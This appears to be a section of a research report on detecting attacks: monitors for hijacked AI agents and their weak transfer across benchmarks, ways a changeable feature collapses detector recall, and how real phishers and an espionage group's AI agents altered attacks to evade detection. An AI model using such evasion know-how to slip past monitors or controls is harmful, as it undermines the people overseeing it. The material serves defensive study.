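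Hard negatives are probably much rarer in real traffic than in this benchmark. If they made up 1% of benign sessions, this detector's precision would be about 0.115, close to the upper end of the range. But they can matter more for a better detector. If a detector flags 1 in 10,000 ordinary sessions and 5% of hard negatives, hard negatives will cause about five-sixths of its false alerts even when they make up only 1% of benign sessions.

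Detectors may also mistake a topic or style for an attack. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) trained classifiers to recognise covertly manipulative answers from AI models, such as those containing hidden advertising. The classifiers often flagged harmless answers with similar vocabulary or style. When the same kind of manipulation appeared in a context missing from the training data, F1 fell below 0.15 for several categories.

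### New tools and a second benchmark

An agent's tools change over time, so Abbasi and colleagues tested what happens when a detector doesn't recognise them. They hid a growing share of the tool names from detectors that had learned to use those names. With every name visible, the sequence detector had the highest AUROC of the three that don't read the text, and the behaviour detector had the lowest. The order changed when about half of the tool calls involved unknown tools. With every name hidden, the sequence detector's false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%, and its AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674, below the behaviour detector's 0.830.

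The cause was that the training data contained only familiar tools. The sequence detector represents any unfamiliar tool with a single placeholder, and it never learned what that placeholder should mean. When Abbasi and colleagues replaced a random fifth of the tool names with the placeholder during training, the AUROC with all names hidden was 0.794 and the false-positive rate stayed at or below 7%. Performance with familiar tools did not decline.

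They then tested the trained detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded sessions from five AI models. The table shows AUROC. The "step meaning" detector converts the text of each step into numbers that represent its meaning.

| Detector | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
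| Behaviour and tool names | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence of calls | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step meaning | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Full text | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

Every detector trained on AgentDrift did about as well on AgentDojo as random guessing. The same kinds of detector did much better when they trained on other AgentDojo sessions (last column), so AgentDojo can be learned.

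The near-perfect scores came mostly from quirks of the benchmarks. In AgentDrift, each category of session is worded differently. The text "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary benign training sessions, 5% of hijacked ones and no hard negatives. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appears in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no benign session. Checking only for these phrases gives an AUROC of 0.998, but an attacker could use different words. The phrases also appear in 95% of sessions where the attack failed, so this rule mainly detects attempts, not successful hijacks.

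AgentDojo and AgentDrift differ in their attacks, how they define a hijack, and their tools, with only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also appearing in AgentDrift. The experiment can't show which difference caused the failure. Abbasi and colleagues tested transfer in one direction between one pair of benchmarks, so other pairs might give better results.

AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. This suggests that judging whether an action serves the user's request generalizes better than learning what hijacked sessions look like in one data set. However, Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it with that benchmark in mind.

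Most of the monitor's alerts would still be false. It flagged 90.0% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of benign ones, so an alert multiplies the odds of a hijack by only about five. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, precision would be 0.096. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Llama, precision rose to 0.320 on AgentDojo but was only 0.054 on AgentDrift. The AgentDojo figure is uncertain because it depends on about 15 false alerts among 392 benign sessions.

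General language models also beat specialised safety classifiers on *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict from an agent's early steps if it will commit an unethical act. Three classifiers had average F1 scores from 0.18 to 0.26, while the general model Gemma3-27B scored 0.84. But half of the benchmark's cases are positive, so flagging everything would score 0.667. One very small general model got exactly this score in all five subject areas, well above the specialised classifiers, though it probably wasn't distinguishing the cases at all.

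Several of the AgentDrift detectors relied on a feature that attackers can change directly. When Abbasi and colleagues changed it in the hijacked sessions, the recall of two detectors fell from about 70–80% to almost zero. They did not check whether the altered attacks would still have hijacked the agent, and they did not test an attacker who adapts to the detector. The feature is much like sign A in the earlier two-sign example, and a test on fixed sessions does not penalize a detector for relying on it.

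The exact figures may not apply to commercial products. AgentDrift is synthetic and comes from a single generator, and the trained detectors are simple models or a reconstruction of a published design. Abbasi and colleagues planned the monitor's tests in advance, but they settled parts of the rest of their analysis after seeing some of the results. They advise security teams to check a detector's threshold on their own traffic before trusting its alerts.

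## How attackers respond to detectors in use

Simulated attackers can make only the changes that researchers allow. Companies that run detectors see what real attackers change, though they often have to guess why.

### The cycle at Facebook

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes Facebook's defences at a time when they checked 25 billion actions a day. The paper divides the contest with attackers into four phases. In the first, the attack is under way and Facebook has not noticed it. In the second, Facebook has noticed but is still preparing a response. In the third, the response works and the attacker has not yet realised. In the fourth, the attacker looks for a way around the response, and the cycle starts again. Facebook tries to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two.

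In one example, phishers hijacked Facebook accounts and sent messages with predictable subject lines to hundreds of the owners' friends. Facebook filtered messages by their text and volume. The phishers then broke up the text with punctuation, HTML tags and images, and spread their messages over more channels. Facebook responded by using spam reports, IP addresses and signs of obfuscation. Attackers then had to use botnets and proxy networks around the world to get around the IP address checks.

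Text is much like sign A in the earlier example, and IP addresses are much like sign B, except that attackers eventually changed their IP addresses too. The IP checks made attacks more expensive without ending them. Stein and colleagues therefore choose features partly by how expensive they are for an attacker to change. They also hide their responses from attackers. For example, a suspected phisher may still see the messages he has sent, although nobody else can.

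As a rough comparison, matching similar text works well against chain letters. Stein and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of a determined opponent. The people who forward a chain letter mostly believe it and aren't trying to get past a filter.

Attacks on Facebook could spread within hours. Facebook detected one phishing campaign in its eighth hour, after it had grown rapidly through newly hijacked accounts. Stein and colleagues would rather have a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. They say that attackers can also change their methods quickly, but their timeline of the campaign shows only how fast it spread and how fast Facebook responded. The phishing example gives the order of the moves without dates, so another team can't use it to decide how often to retrain.

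Attackers can also get around a defence by changing what they ask victims to do. Facebook's *My first year fighting spam* describes a scam that tricks people into running malicious code in their own browsers. After browser makers added protections, the scammers asked people to open the browser's programming console themselves. A model in which attackers only reword their messages would not include this kind of change.

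### Phishing pages that got past a working detector

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. Research on evasion often assumes an attacker who uses a model's gradients, which show how each small change to an input would alter the score. Apruzzese and colleagues found no real incident that used this method in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures.

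Apruzzese and colleagues asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, the vast majority of which were unlike anything in its training data. They attribute most of the failures to "natural" changes that the developers could not have predicted.

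Two researchers studied 100 pages chosen from those remaining and tried to infer how each had confused the detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the results.

| Apparent method | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changed style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
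| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined more than one method. None of these methods requires knowledge of machine learning. A blurry logo may also be the result of carelessness, and only the phisher could confirm that it was meant to fool a detector.

The way the company collected the pages may also have excluded the most successful evasions. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector of this kind that blocks pages with high scores, treats those with low scores as benign and sends those in between to human analysts. If the 9,000 uncertain pages came from such a queue, they exclude any phishing page that the detector confidently accepted. Pages from an attacker who used gradients successfully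 would probably be among those excluded. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that some attackers may use gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

Facebook's later spam detector has four layers, and the first ones block attackers who send large numbers of test messages. Its decisions aren't immediate, so a spammer may not learn which message caused a block. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries, the usual way researchers measure the effort an attack takes, therefore misses the time people spend on it.

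Later papers often repeat the conclusion about gradients, but they don't always add evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says, citing Apruzzese and colleagues, that there is no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients to evade intrusion detectors. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) re-examines published "real-world" attacks and identifies those that academics carried out without malice, those that wouldn't have achieved a real attacker's goals, and those that ordinary security measures could largely have prevented.

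In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested published detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023 and examined 6,000 of the failures by hand. They found 13 kinds of visible change to logos, such as new colours or fonts. Some pages had no login form, which defeats a detector that looks for one. The failures show which pages the detectors miss, but the phishers may never have faced these research detectors, so they may not have designed the pages to evade them.

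### What this means for the manipulation set

Robust training of image classifiers often allows only tiny changes to each pixel, so its guarantee doesn't cover a phisher who removes a logo.

How attackers find their changes matters less than which changes they make. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep whichever works best, without using gradients. Engineers can still use gradients in training to search a set of realistic manipulations quickly. The phishing pages are evidence of which manipulations belong in that set, but they don't show how a defender should search it.

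The set should also include changes that make an attack less convincing. Yuan and colleagues surveyed 470 people, telling them that the study was about phishing, and found that the real phishing pages that had confused the detector were easier to recognise than ordinary ones. Draganovic and colleagues did not tell their 126 participants that the study was about phishing, and found that some of the pages fooled most people while others fooled few.

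A less convincing page can be the better choice for a phisher. In an invented example, an accurate copy of a bank's page fools 30% of the people who see it, but a detector blocks 90% of visits, so the page catches 3 victims per 100 attempted visits. A copy with a blurred logo fools only 15% of the people who see it, but the detector blocks just 20% of visits, so this page catches 12. Engineers who required every altered attack to be as convincing as the original would leave out the more profitable page.

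The 100 pages can't provide the full set of changes to harden a detector against, because they show only what phishers had already tried. In experiments by McFadden and colleagues, detectors hardened with half of the available changes had almost no protection once attackers used the rest. A team could start with the changes seen in real attacks, then add others that would require about as little of an attacker's money and working time.

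### Telling a response from ordinary drift

After a team installs a detector, its recall may fall because attackers responded to it or because attacks changed for another reason. Ji and colleagues' results show how hard it can be to tell these causes apart. A detector called Phishpedia caught 74.5% of the pages that imitated brands on its original list of logos, and 88.0% when the list included more versions of those brands' logos. Some phishers may have deliberately chosen a version that detectors lacked, but others may have copied a company's new logo.

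The history of the phishing kit LogoKit is similarly ambiguous. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *LogoKit Phishing Kit Screenshots Victim Sites in Real Time*, LogoKit was already fetching brand logos in 2021, and by July 2026 it was building a separate login page for each victim, with a live screenshot of the employer's website as the background. This might help it evade detectors that recognise repeated pages, or it might just fool more people.

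Field data rarely show whether attackers changed their behavior because of a detector. A company usually installs a detector everywhere at once, so nobody sees what attackers would have done without it. Late labels also make it harder to tell when the behavior changed. The fall in recall in the TESSERACT tests could likewise reflect either a response to detectors or changes that attackers would have made anyway.

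Staggered deployment would provide a comparison. Suppose a company runs many similar services and installs a rule against sign A in a randomly chosen half of them. The numbers below are invented.

| | Attacks with sign A, before | Attacks with sign A, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services with the rule | 95% | 40% | −55 points |
| Services without it | 95% | 80% | −15 points |

The 15-point fall without the rule is an estimate of ordinary drift, and the other 40 points are an estimate of the response to the rule. With 100 independent attacks in each of the four groups, the 95% margin of error on the 40-point estimate is about 14 points, and it would be wider if many of the attacks came from the same campaign. The company also has to find the attacks without relying on the rule, such as through victims' reports.

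The comparison is more reliable when the services attract different attackers. Attackers who use one tool for all the services may drop A everywhere. A will then become rarer even in services without the rule, and the company will mistake part of the response for drift. Attackers who use A may also move to the services without the rule, which lowers A's share in the services with it even though no attacker has changed methods.

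Another design is to withhold a detector's effects. Facebook's system could suppress its responses for a small group of users, and engineers could then check, for example, whether people rejected the friend requests that a classifier had labelled unwanted. This measures the classifier's accuracy without its own actions interfering. It doesn't measure adaptation by itself, because attackers who have adapted to the blocks on everyone else will send the same altered attacks to this group. To measure adaptation, the company would have to leave some randomly chosen campaigns unblocked and see which campaigns change, which would harm some users.

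Comparing rules within one service does less harm. A team could take several signs of attack that are about equally common and equally easy to change, block attacks that show any of a random half of them, and silently record the rest. If the signs that trigger blocks disappear faster, attackers are probably responding to the blocks. But an attacker who rewrites a whole tool may remove both kinds of sign, so this test can also underestimate the response.

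Investigators can sometimes directly observe how attackers respond to detection. Anthropic's misuse report describes an espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware when security products detected it. Investigators don't need a comparison group to see that detection caused those changes.

Most changes in the misuse of AI services are hard to interpret, because a company may release a new model and new safeguards together. If attackers then give the model longer tasks, they may be taking advantage of its abilities. If they split a request across several accounts, they may be avoiding a classifier or just working around a usage limit. To separate the effects of the classifier from those of the model, a company could first add the new classifier to the old model for randomly chosen groups of accounts, and release the new model later.

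### When attacks become more common

Prevalence can change too, even if no attacker learns anything about the detector. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient and to let them attack more targets, without much change in their goals. Its blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 24, 2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers were using AI agent software designed for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

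Three weeks earlier, the agency had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of vulnerabilities being discovered. The two statements are about different things, so they don't show that attacks rose sharply in those three weeks.

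Japan has published counts. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) lists reports of data breaches caused by unauthorised access.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

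The daily rate in early October was about five times September's. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the total for the previous fiscal year as 1,256. However, the commission dates reports by when it received them, not when the attacks happened. A contractor and its client may also both report the same breach, so one attack on a contractor with many clients could produce many reports. The figures are preliminary and leave out most financial and telecom companies.

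The counts don't show how much of the rise is due to AI. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office is more cautious, saying that attackers may have used AI to choose targets and break in, according to *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (ScanNetSecurity, 2026).

A rise in attacks can make a detector look better while more attacks get through. If attacks rise from 1 in 1,000 sessions to 5 in 1,000, the precision of the earlier intrusion detector, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, rises from 8% to 31%. But it misses 500 attacks per million sessions instead of 100. The best threshold also changes. Suppose the team used to raise an alert when the probability of an attack was at least 1%, and each type of error is as harmful as before. The earlier correction for prevalence then lowers the threshold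 on the old model's scores to about 0.2%.

Prevalence can also fall because a detector works. Stein and colleagues try to make attacks unprofitable, partly by catching fake accounts before they become useful. If attackers give up, the detector's precision will fall.

Cheaper attacks can also make it worthwhile to evade a detector that few people use. In the earlier malware example, only ten companies had the detector, so rewriting the malware would have gained the attacker just $100 and cost $500. If an AI agent could do the rewrite for $50, evading the detector would be profitable.
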